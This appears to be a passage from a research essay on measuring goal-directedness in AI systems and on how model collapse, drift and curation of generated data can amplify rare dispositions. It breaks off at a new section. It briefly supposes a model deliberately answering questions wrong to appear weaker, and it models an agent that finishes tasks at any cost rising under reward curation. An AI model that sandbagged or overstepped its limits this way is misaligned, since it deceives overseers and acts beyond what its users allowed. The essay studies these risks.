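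Narrow behaviour does not by itself show that an agent has extreme values. An agent with broad, easily satisfied wants may take the most convenient option every time. The goal that best fits its behaviour will then be an obsession with that option, even though the agent would have accepted many others.

MEG doesn't measure intensity either. Multiplying the utilities by 1,000 divides the best-fitting β by 1,000 and leaves the score unchanged. MacDermott and colleagues designed it this way because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. But a mouse that would cross an electrified floor for cheese and one that would turn back at a puddle both get the maximum score, 0.69, in a dry corridor. That maximum depends on how many options the mouse has and how often it chooses, not on what it would sacrifice.

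The choice of target matters even more. If the target is the system's own actions, and the set of possible utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic system gets the maximum score. This includes the mouse that always turns left, because turning left can be counted as its goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs wouldn't be very insightful. A model that always says "oak" would get the maximum score for the goal of saying "oak". A useful target has to be something in the world that the text affects, such as whether a program runs or a customer buys.

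### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The trouble with scoring a system on its own actions is an instance of a more general problem, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described in 2018. Theorems in decision theory show that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Shah pointed out that any behaviour can be described this way. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each situation, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to anything else, though we wouldn't ordinarily say that it pursues a goal. The theorems therefore don't show that any sufficiently intelligent AI would pursue goals and might be dangerous as a result, as some writers had inferred.

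Shah concluded that the theorems alone don't show that an intelligent system will have goals. That inference needs a further premise, for instance that people will want to build goal-directed systems or that training will favour them. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, a 2019 reply, argued that Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complicated.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagreed more sharply and raised two objections. The first is that Shah's argument concerns which behaviours are logically possible, when the important question is which are likely. Consistency may make some behaviours much more common than others even if it rules none out. The second is that consistency applies to an agent's preferences as well as its actions. The twitching robot looks consistent from outside, but if it has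 preferences that conflict with its twitching, it has a reason to change.

Grace gives the example of an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership without the morning classes that justified the upgrade. We could invent a utility function that favours exactly this series of purchases. But if the assistant actually has preferences for saving money and for better memberships, and applies them with inconsistent strength, it is wasting money by its own standards, and either the assistant or its developers have a reason to fix it. Grace expects such repairs to make systems more goal-directed on average, because conflicting efforts cancel out, but doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and humans are still inconsistent after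 hundreds of thousands of years.

Grace's objections seem right to me about goals in general. Training adds to the pressure towards consistency, because a developer who rewards results will tend to weed out systems whose choices go in circles. But this pressure doesn't make a system pursue its goals more intensely. In another of Grace's examples, a creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones probably settles on twelve. It is now more consistent, but its exchange rate is as moderate as before, and nothing in the argument would push that rate to a million blue balls.

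### What choice frequencies hide

The same difficulty arises when researchers infer utilities from choices. In the standard model of noisy choice, the probability of picking the better of two options is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta}}$$

where Δ is the gap in utility between them. Only the product of β and Δ appears in the formula. If a model picks one option 98% of the time, the product is about 4. That fits a small gap of 0.5 with a very reliable chooser (β = 8), and it fits a gap of 4 with a much noisier one (β = 1) equally well. No number of repetitions of the question will separate the two.

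The same problem arises in research on consumer choice. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* describes an argument that many apparent differences in taste between shoppers are differences in scale, in which all of a shopper's weights go up or down together. A shopper whose weights are all small chooses more randomly, and someone comparing raw weights might conclude that this shopper cares less about everything.

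If an agent's utility is a weighted sum of the amounts of A and B, a researcher who fits the model to its choices recovers only each weight multiplied by β. The researcher can still find the agent's exchange rate between A and B by dividing one fitted weight by the other, which cancels β.

| Agent | Fitted weight on A | Fitted weight on B | How often it picks one A over one B | Units of B it would give up for one A |
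|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, moderate | 8 | 2 | 99.8% | 4 |
| Erratic, moderate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 65% | 4 |
| Reliable, lopsided | 8 | 0.01 | 99.97% | 800 |

In a test that offered only a choice between one unit of A and one unit of B, the first and third agents would look equally obsessed with A, and the second would look fairly relaxed. Comparing their exchange rates groups them differently. When the choice is between one unit of A and ten units of B, the first agent almost always takes the B, while the third still almost always takes the A.

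The cancellation works only if the errors really are noise and the noise is the same for both goods. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It divides an agent into a reward function, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, the process that turns wants into actions, including any biases. It proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

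A mouse that always goes to the cheese could want the cheese and choose well, hate the cheese and reliably choose the worst action by its own standards, or want nothing and follow a rule. More observation can't show which explanation is right, since all three predict every move correctly.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails to settle what an agent wants, because the simplest explanations include absurd ones. "It wants nothing and does this" needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and so does "it wants to do exactly what it does", the construction in Shah's argument. A realistic account of a human, with sensible wants and a list of biases, is more complicated than either. Reversing both the wants and the planner gives an account about as simple as the original.

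This result concerns what follows from behaviour alone. With people, we also assume, for instance, that they don't usually try to fail, which is reasonable because we know something about how people work. Knowledge of an AI system's training or internal workings could justify similar assumptions about it. An exchange rate fitted to a model's choices is reliable only to the extent that the model's errors are random, and they are not random if, for example, the model favours whichever option comes first.

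### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

If a powerful AI does something we don't want, it matters whether it would do the same thing again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this by giving models the same questions many times and splitting their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. At zero, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at one, its mistakes are completely inconsistent.

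The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about the model's attitude to situations such as being disconnected. On one of the attitude questions, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time. The consistency measure for software repairs compared which tests the finished code passed, so two different programs that both worked didn't count as inconsistent.

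The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were about as accurate as the others but considerably less consistent. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones, while on the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy.

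In a further experiment, small models were trained to imitate an algorithm that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models got closer to that point, but bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased. The models seemed to learn the target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements are useful, but they support this conclusion less directly than it may seem. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance from 0.10 to 0.08, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 80%, although the model has become more accurate and more consistent.

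Low variance also isn't evidence of a goal. Hägele and colleagues describe bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal, but a model that always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a large bias and simply has a fact wrong. The mouse that always turns left makes the same mistake every time the cheese is on the right. Low variance means that an error is repeatable, so neither repeating the question nor averaging many answers will fix it. To call the error pursuit, we would need to see the system adjust its actions to keep reaching the same wrong result.

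A model whose output varies widely can still be pursuing a goal. For example, a model with the goal of appearing weaker than it is could deliberately answer a random third of questions wrong, and its errors would look like noise. I know of no reason to think the models in this study did so, but the method couldn't have detected it.

The tasks also limit the conclusion. Every task on which bias was measured had a clear right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously flawed. They say that where developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve. No task required a model to give anything up to pursue a goal, so the results are not evidence for or against intense pursuit.

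### Four tests

A system's behavior in its usual circumstances fits too many explanations, so an experimenter has to change the circumstances. Four changes are especially useful, and they work best together.

The simplest way to tell a goal from a habit is to change the surroundings so that the usual action no longer leads to the usual result. If we move the cheese, a mouse that wants it will change direction, but a mouse that turns left out of habit will still turn left. MacDermott and colleagues suggest something similar for separating real goals from spurious ones, because MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where someone measured it. A real goal should also predict what the system does in new situations. In a simulation like BioBlue, an experimenter could swap the labels on the two stocks partway through, or reverse which one earns more.

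Another is to block the usual route and leave a less obvious one open. A system with a goal should look for the other route, if it can find it, while a system with a habit will try the blocked route again or fall back on its next habit. Parikh's census gives some idea of how a chatbot might fall back on its next habit. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. If we banned "oak", most models would presumably name the next most likely tree, and it would be very surprising if one tried to bring up oaks some other way.

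Making a system give up more to continue its behaviour tests how intensely it pursues a goal, provided that the first two tests have already given evidence of one. On its own this test is misleading, because a habit can continue whatever the system has to give up. A jammed car horn keeps sounding however much it annoys the neighbours, even though it has no goal. The system should also have to give up something that other tests have shown it values, since losing something it doesn't care about is no sacrifice.

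The remaining test is to supply enough of the goal and see whether the system turns to something else. A hungry mouse and an obsessive one may both cross the electrified floor for cheese, but only the obsessive one crosses it again after a large meal. The experimenter has to know how much would satisfy the goal. A full mouse that keeps collecting cheese may be storing food for the winter and will stop when it has enough, so the experimenter has to supply a winter's worth of cheese before concluding that the mouse fails to stop.

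## What repeated training on generated data removes

When a model learns from an earlier model's output, rare behaviour tends to disappear first, even if nobody selects against it, because a finite sample sometimes misses it. Chance can also make rare behaviour common, so repeated training could in principle produce a model that does nothing but pursue one goal relentlessly. How likely that is depends mostly on how common such behaviour was in the first model.

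### One generation

In each generation, developers fit a model to some text, sample new text from it, and fit the next model to the sample. Suppose a model completes "Time is a" with "river" 80% of the time, "thief" 19.9% and "sandwich" 0.1%, and developers sample 1,000 completions. They might get "river" 812 times, "thief" 188 times and "sandwich" zero times. A new model that learns these frequencies perfectly will produce "river" 81.2% of the time and never produce "sandwich".

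The sandwich is now permanently lost, because a model that never generates it can't add it to a later training set. The next round of sampling also starts from 81.2% rivers, and nothing moves that figure back towards 80%.

If an output has probability $p$ and developers draw $M$ independent samples, the chance that it never appears is

$$(1-p)^M$$

In 1,000 samples, an output with a probability of 1% is almost certain to appear. An output with a probability of 0.1% is missing 37% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.01% is missing 90% of the time.

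Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, ran this loop on books by Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a trigram model, which chooses each word from the words that followed the previous two in its training text. After 12 generations, each of which replaced the whole corpus with generated text, between 41% and 47% of the original vocabulary remained, but only a sixth to a fifth of the three-word sequences did. Sequences are lost more easily than words because all three words have to survive and appear again in the right order.

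Chance accounts for nearly all of this kind of loss. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, ran a similar loop on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick*, with 30,000 words and punctuation marks per generation. About a fifth of the rare words remained after 12 generations. A simulation that only redrew words at random, in proportion to their previous frequencies, predicted the surviving share to within three percentage points at every generation.

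### Three sources of error

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) popularized the term "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model starts to lose the tails of the original data distribution, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They trace both to three kinds of error that build up over generations of models.

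Statistical approximation error is the loss of the sandwich. It comes from having a finite sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

Functional expressivity error occurs when a model is too simple to represent the data. If the data form two separate humps and the model can only fit a single bell curve, it will assign a lot of probability to the empty space between them, however much data it is trained on. Without other sources of error, this happens only in the first generation, because the next generation's data already follow a single bell curve.

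Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure, which may not find the best fit even when the model could represent it and the data are unlimited.

Finite sampling can only remove outputs or change their frequencies, but the other two errors can also create outputs that nobody wrote, so repeated training can make output more spread out. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models, the kind that generate most AI images, on simulated data made of several clusters. When only 10% of each generation's data was fresh, the samples scattered increasingly far from the clusters over 20 generations. So repeated training doesn't guarantee low output entropy, although finite sampling alone produces it.

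### Neutral drift

In a small population, a gene variant that doesn't affect survival can become more or less common by luck, because some animals happen to leave more offspring than others. Biologists call this effect of finite sampling neutral drift, and the standard description of it is the Wright–Fisher model. Riis shows that when a language model learns only the frequency of each word, and generated text replaces the whole corpus every generation, the training loop is exactly a Wright–Fisher process.

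Let $\mu$ be an output's current share of the corpus. If thieves make up 20% of the model's output, they will on average make up 20% of the next sample, so the expected share doesn't change:

$$E[\mu_{\text{next}}] = \mu$$

The actual share varies around that average with variance $\mu(1-\mu)/M$. Each generation starts from the previous generation's share, so these deviations accumulate. Eventually the share reaches 0% or 100% and stays there, because those are the only values at which the variance is zero.

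The chance of each ending follows from the fact that the average never changes. Suppose an output starts with $k$ copies in a corpus of $M$, and let $P$ be the chance that it eventually takes over. At the end it has $M$ copies with probability $P$ and none otherwise, so its average final count is $MP$. The average was $k$ at the start and must still be $k$, which gives

$$P = \frac{k}{M}$$

An output's chance of being the only one left therefore equals its starting share. Shumailov and colleagues reach the same result for outputs drawn from a fixed list.

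Riis also considers developers who replace only part of the corpus each time. This slows the process but doesn't change the odds. The part they keep comes from the current corpus, which has already drifted, so it keeps the recent random changes too. Keeping the original human text has a different effect, because that text doesn't drift.

### How far the surviving output can wander

Drift looks a little different when outputs are numbers and the model fits a bell curve to them. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation estimates a mean and a spread from a fixed number of the last generation's samples, the spread shrinks to zero while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean shifts with each generation and nothing pulls it back. *Position* points out that the shrinking spread doesn't cause this growth.

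The model usually doesn't end up somewhere extreme. The steps get smaller as the spread shrinks, so the mean eventually settles in each run. With large samples, the typical run ends about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it started, in either direction. The average distance grows without limit because a minority of runs go much further, with about one in twenty ending more than 4.3 standard deviations away.

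Repeated training on generated data can, by chance, make a model's opinion unusual as well as uniform. Suppose the model's suggestions for a top tax rate are spread around 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. After enough generations, it will suggest the same rate every time. That rate will probably be within a few points of 40%, but there is about a 5% chance that it will be more than 21 points away, with either direction equally likely.

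### A rare disposition under drift

Suppose that 0.1% of a model's outputs show relentless pursuit of a goal, and that we can treat this disposition like a word. The table shows how drift affects it. The last column uses the standard result from population genetics that a rare variant that takes over needs about $2M$ generations on average to do so.

| Outputs sampled per generation | Chance it is missing from the next training set | Chance it eventually takes over | Average generations needed if it does |
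|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.1% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 200,000 |

With 1,000 samples, there is about a 37% chance that the disposition is missing from the first new training set. By the tenth generation, it has disappeared in about 84% of cases. If a thousand developers each ran the loop separately for long enough, about 999 would end up with models that never pursue anything relentlessly, and one with a model that always does. All thousand models would have an output entropy of zero.

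Drift therefore doesn't tend to make goals more intense. If we scored every output for intensity, the expected average would stay the same from one generation to the next. Drift turns a mixture of behaviours into a single behaviour, usually one that was already common. If relentless pursuit made up 60% of the outputs at the start, it would have a 60% chance of becoming the only behaviour, but the developers would already have had a serious problem before they generated any data.

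Pure resampling also can't produce a behaviour more intense than any in the original mixture, since every output it produces is a copy of one already there. If the most extreme trade-off in the corpus is a loss of ten units of B for a gain of one unit of A, resampling won't produce a loss of a thousand for the same gain. Producing that would require a learner that extrapolates, or a step that favours some outputs over others.

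### How dispositions differ from words

A disposition isn't really like a word, and some of the differences matter a lot for this argument.

A 0.1% rate of relentless behaviour could mean two things. A model might have a 0.1% chance of behaving relentlessly in each situation, which is roughly what the drift calculation describes. Or it might always behave relentlessly in one kind of situation that makes up 0.1% of its use, such as managing two stocks for a hundred steps. In the second case, losing the examples leaves the next model with no examples of that situation, rather than with examples of moderate behaviour in it.

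If the previous two words never appeared together in its training data, Riis's trigram model predicts from the last word alone, and if that word never appeared either, it uses overall word frequencies. This makes its prose more generic. A neural network has no such explicit rule, so what it does in a situation missing from its training data depends on how it generalises. It may or may not carry over moderate behaviour from similar situations, and the lost examples could be the ones from which it learned when to stop.

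The outputs that express a disposition aren't independent. One persistent agent can produce thousands of similar actions in a single long run, and a sample either includes that run or leaves it out. A thousand actions from ten runs are closer to ten independent data points than to a thousand, so a disposition can appear or disappear faster than the size of the dataset suggests.

On the other hand, a neural network can keep a disposition without any direct examples of it. It gives every possible token at least a little probability, so nothing disappears permanently the way the sandwich did. It may also have been trained on enough novels about obsession to imitate an obsessive character even if its latest training data contain none.

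Models that train on the same amount of their own text can lose variety at different speeds. *Break Step* (2026) ran self-training loops on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on those. Two StableLM models, a Minitron and a Granite lost variety in vocabulary fastest, while the Qwen and SmolLM models lost it more slowly. If only sampling mattered, the speeds would be about the same, apart from differences in how varied the models were at the start. The filter means that this wasn't pure drift, but the experiment suggests that the model matters as well as the sample.

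### The OPT-125m experiment

The best-known experiment on language models also differs from pure drift. Shumailov and colleagues used Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles and measured its perplexity on held-out articles. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34.

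They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model generate the 64 that followed each block, and trained the next generation on the output. Each generation began from a pretrained model, so only text passed from one to the next. When they kept none of the original data, later models did worse, with perplexity 20 to 28 points higher. When they mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation, performance fell only slightly. The models made five passes through the data in the first set-up and ten in the second, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

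Shumailov and colleagues generated the new text with a five-way beam search. This method keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and outputs the most likely one it has found, rather than drawing tokens at random. It always favours likely text, so some of the rare text disappeared because of selection. In another respect the set-up was gentler than pure drift, because every block that the models continued came from a human-written article.

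Le repeated the experiment without either feature. The models started with no text and drew tokens according to their actual probabilities. After ten generations of training on generated text alone, perplexity had risen from 47 to 102, but 59% of the rare words remained. Drift alone would have left only 33%, so something was restoring rare words.

The most likely source was the pretrained model, from which every generation started. Le tested this with abstracts of research papers written after Meta had trained OPT-125m, mixing in 30% fresh abstracts each time. When each generation started from the original pretrained weights, the models got worse at predicting rare words for a while and then levelled off. When each generation started from the previous generation's weights, they did worse and were still declining when the experiment ended. A disposition from a model's original training, whether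 relentless or moderate, could presumably persist in the same way.

Later generations in the original experiment lost the first model's rare outputs, but they also produced text that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with churches in the Perpendicular Revival style, while the ninth generation continued with jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The first model assigned high probability to most of the later text, but there was also a growing long tail of text that it assigned very low probability.

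A list that repeats one phrase about jackrabbits with a different colour each time looks more like a failure to stop repeating than like an obsession with jackrabbits, which would look more like steering every conversation to them. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition, the models produced less likely continuations and performed even worse, with perplexity doubling compared with the original.

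### What counts as collapse

Whether this experiment shows model collapse depends on the definition. *Position* reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions, none of which concerns what a model would give up for a goal. Three require a model's average error on real data to rise, whether by any amount, catastrophically, or without limit. One concerns how much a model benefits from additional data. The other four concern the distribution of outputs: variety shrinks to nothing, whole categories vanish or blur together, tails disappear, or outputs appear that have no counterpart in the real data.

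*Position* argues that the OPT-125m result, which it takes from an earlier version of the paper, counts as collapse under the last of these definitions but not under three others: error that rises without limit, categories that vanish or blur together, and tails that disappear. Perplexity rose and then settled between 12.5% and 50% above the first model's, and the later models mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned high probability. The argument seems right about unlimited error, although the result is still collapse for anyone who counts any rise in error. It is less convincing about the tails, because a model that increasingly writes likely text is probably losing some of its unlikely text, even if it also adds new oddities.

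Researchers can disagree about whether a single graph shows collapse. *Position* describes an image model whose error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team disagreed, since the error had stopped rising.

### How soon it happens

Researchers also disagree about whether any of this will happen outside a laboratory. The most alarming results come from experiments that discard all earlier data after each generation. *Position* objects that, in practice, generated text accumulates alongside existing human text instead of replacing it. Several mathematical results show that in this case average error stays bounded, even as the human share of the text approaches zero.

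Even when developers discard all earlier data, they can limit the damage by generating more data each time. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) study a case where each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve whose spread is known. With $n$ samples every time, each generation adds $1/n$ to the expected squared error, so the error grows without limit. If the sample starts at $n$ and doubles every generation, the total error never exceeds $2/n$, twice the error from the real data alone. In general, they find that keeping the error bounded requires the sample to grow faster than in proportion to the number of generations, and faster still if the estimates are biased.

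*Position* also calculates that, under pure drift, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. Public text contains about a quadrillion tokens, so by this calculation developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

That is a good reason not to worry about models that can produce only one output, but a weaker reason not to worry about the loss of rare behaviour, which starts in the first generation. The relevant sample size for a disposition is the number of examples of the situation that reveals it. A dataset with a trillion tokens might contain only a few hundred examples of an AI system having to choose between finishing a task and obeying an instruction to stop. Drift among those examples would be fast, however large the rest of the dataset.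 Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than the internet, which makes the problem worse.

*Position* allows for this in its forecast. It expects models to lose some of the tails without a catastrophic rise in average error, and says it is unclear how much they will lose and how quickly.

### Keeping real data

Mixing in fresh human data changes where the process ends. Population geneticists would compare it to migration, in which newcomers keep bringing back variants that the local population has lost. If a fraction $f$ of each training set is fresh, and an output's share is $\mu$ in the current model and $\mu_0$ in human data, its expected share in the next training set is

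$$(1-f)\mu + f\mu_0$$

The share now tends to return to its human level. A share of 0% or 100% is no longer permanent, because fresh data can bring back what the model has lost.

Le measured how many rare words survived with different amounts of fresh data.

| Fresh data per generation | Trigram model on Darwin, 12 generations | OPT-125m on Wikipedia, 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
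| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

For the trigram model, the first 10% of fresh data made the biggest difference. When Le kept every past corpus instead of replacing it, no rare words disappeared from the training data, because the original text stayed in it.

Suppose that the relentless disposition appears in 0.1% of human data, and that 100 of every 1,000 training examples are fresh. The fresh examples in any one generation have only about a 10% chance of including it, so it may be absent for long stretches. Without fresh data, it would probably disappear permanently, with a small chance of taking over completely. Fresh data prevents both outcomes, because it keeps reintroducing the disposition, while nearly all the fresh examples show something else.

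Mixing human data into training pulls the model only towards what those data contain. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove that under fairly general conditions, models that learn from an accumulating mixture of real and generated data converge to the distribution of the real data. If the real data are biased in a fixed way, the models converge to the biased distribution. By the same logic, if the human data contained too much relentless behaviour, fresh samples of the same kind would keep that behaviour in the model.

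Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters for 50 rounds. With no real data, the variety of its output fell almost to zero and its entropy dropped substantially. With 10% real data, neither collapsed, and its predictions of real text kept improving. The proof doesn't directly cover the standard way of training language models, so the experiment is better evidence about them, though it used a small model.

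Khelifa and colleagues analyze diffusion models that make only small errors in each generation. They find that if a fraction $f$ of the training data is fresh, the contribution of an old error is multiplied by $(1-f)^2$ per generation. After ten generations, about 12% of it is left with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth with 50%. New errors arrive in every generation, so the total doesn't fall to zero unless the new errors do too.

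Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* that earlier guarantees measured distance in a way that makes very different distributions look close together when there are many possible outputs. With a better measure, their theorem guarantees that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of possible outputs, if the ratio of human to generated data grows faster than $n^{2.5}$. For a thousand outputs, $n^{2.5}$ is about 32 million. The theorem doesn't show that less human data would fail, and the experiments suggest that much less is often enough in practice.

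Collapse can depend on which models receive real data as well as on how much there is. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) studied groups of models that learn from each other. They define collapse as an error much larger than the model would have if it were trained on the same amount of natural data. In their analysis, a model collapses if it learns, directly or through others, from a model that has no link to a stable source, such as natural data or a model that no longer changes. A developer's model could therefore collapse despite plenty of human text if the rest of its training data comes from a model that has been learning only from itself.

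Even large amounts of real data can fail to help image models. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on its own pictures. Even when 90% of the images in each round were real, a standard measure of the difference from real images doubled within six rounds. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that results across the field conflict, with a little generated data doing serious harm in some set-ups and real data preventing collapse entirely in others.

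One reason for the disagreement is that chance isn't always the main cause. Yoon and colleagues found that a setting controlling how closely a picture must match its prompt had the biggest influence on the damage. At high values, colours became more saturated and some features more exaggerated with every round, while at low values the pictures became blurrier. The setting pushed the pictures the same way each time, unlike neutral drift, which has no preferred direction.

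## How choosing which generated data to keep changes the result

Chance almost never turns a rare behaviour into the usual one, but choosing which outputs to keep can do it within a few rounds of training. People make such choices constantly. For example, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, users pick one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from the pictures people preferred, not from a representative sample of Midjourney's output. Whether such selection pushes a model towards intense goal pursuit depends on which behaviour the people or scoring models reward.

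### Picking one output from many

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when developers repeat this loop. In each round, the current model produces $K$ candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains on a large number of such picks. Every output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$. The pickers are a little erratic, and they choose candidate $x$ with probability

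$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

With two candidates, the one that is a point ahead wins 73% of the time.

Now suppose $K$ is very large. The sum at the bottom is then close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$ over everything the model produces. An output with probability $p_t(x)$ turns up about $K p_t(x)$ times among the candidates, and each copy wins with a probability of about $e^{r(x)}$ divided by that sum. The two $K$s cancel, which leaves

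$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r}}$$

The denominator is the same for every output. Each round therefore multiplies every probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After $t$ rounds,

$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

If one output scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 per round, or about 22,000 over ten rounds.

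This formula also describes the ideal result of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If the penalty has weight $c$, the best output distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/c}$, so $t$ rounds of curation are equivalent to a penalty of weight $1/t$. For example, ten rounds of people picking pictures they like have the same effect as reward training with a penalty weight of 0.1, even though nobody specified a reward or calculated a penalty.

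The formula also gives the speed of improvement. If we average $e^r$ over the new distribution, we get

$$\text{new average} = \text{old average} + \frac{\text{variance of } e^r}{\text{old average}}$$

The reward therefore rises fastest when the outputs differ most in quality. Ferbach and colleagues assume that the reward has a maximum, so the gains must eventually run out, which can happen only if the variance falls to zero. They prove a similar result for any $K$ of two or more. A small $K$ slows the process because no output can become more than $K$ times as common in one round.

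Curation makes the variance of the reward vanish, but the outputs don't have to become identical. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model converges to the highest-scoring outputs that the first model could already produce, in their original proportions. If a thousand different programs pass every test and tie for the top score, all thousand remain, at least until drift starts to remove some of them, so curation can finish with quite high output entropy.

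### Four behaviours

Suppose a model runs errands, such as booking travel, and behaves in one of four ways. It stops when the result is good enough in 60% of cases, asks before taking costly steps in 25%, declines the task in 14%, and finishes no matter what it takes in 1%. A scoring model measures only how much of the task got done. It gives 3 points for finishing no matter what it takes, 1 point each for stopping at good enough and for asking, and 0 for declining.

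The table compares curation at a very large $K$ with sharpening, which makes likely outputs more likely regardless of their reward. The sharpening here squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, which is what halving the temperature does to a single choice.

| Behaviour | Start | Sharpened once | Curated, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at good enough | 60% | 81.4% | 61.5% | 42.4% | 12.3% |
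| Asks before costly steps | 25% | 14.1% | 25.6% | 17.7% | 5.1% |
| Declines | 14% | 4.4% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Finishes at any cost | 1% | 0.02% | 7.6% | 38.6% | 82.5% |
| Output entropy | 1.41 bits | 0.84 bits | 1.44 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.83 bits |

The sharpened model and the model after three rounds of curation have almost the same entropy, but one of them almost never does whatever it takes to finish, while the other does so more than four times in five. Someone who knew only the entropy could not tell which model they had.

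The rounds in between are more worrying, because a developer who watched for falling entropy as a sign of trouble would see it rise instead. As finishing no matter what goes from 1% to 39%, it catches up with the more common behaviours, which makes the model's output more varied.

Many sampling methods never produce anything below some probability. If the developers discard every behaviour below 5% before they start curating, they remove finishing at any cost, and no amount of curation brings it back, since multiplying zero by $e^3$ still gives zero. Three rounds of curation then produce a model that stops at good enough 70% of the time, asks 29% of the time and almost never declines. The cut-off has to come first because a single round of curation raises finishing at any cost to 7.6%, which is above the cut-off.

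If developers sharpen and curate in every round, the result depends on the starting shares. Sharpening squares the ratio of finishing at any cost to stopping at good enough, which reduces rare behaviours more the rarer they are. Curation multiplies that ratio by $e^2$, about 7.4, because finishing at any cost has a two-point advantage in reward. The relentless behaviour therefore becomes more common only if it starts out more than about 14% as common as stopping. Here it starts at one sixtieth, well below that, so it becomes rarer each round.

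Real language models apply temperature and cut-offs to tokens, not to whole behaviours, which makes cut-offs much less reliable as a safeguard against rare behaviour. A model that makes five choices in a row, each with a probability of 40%, produces a sequence with a probability of about 1% without choosing an unlikely token.

### When curation goes beyond the first model

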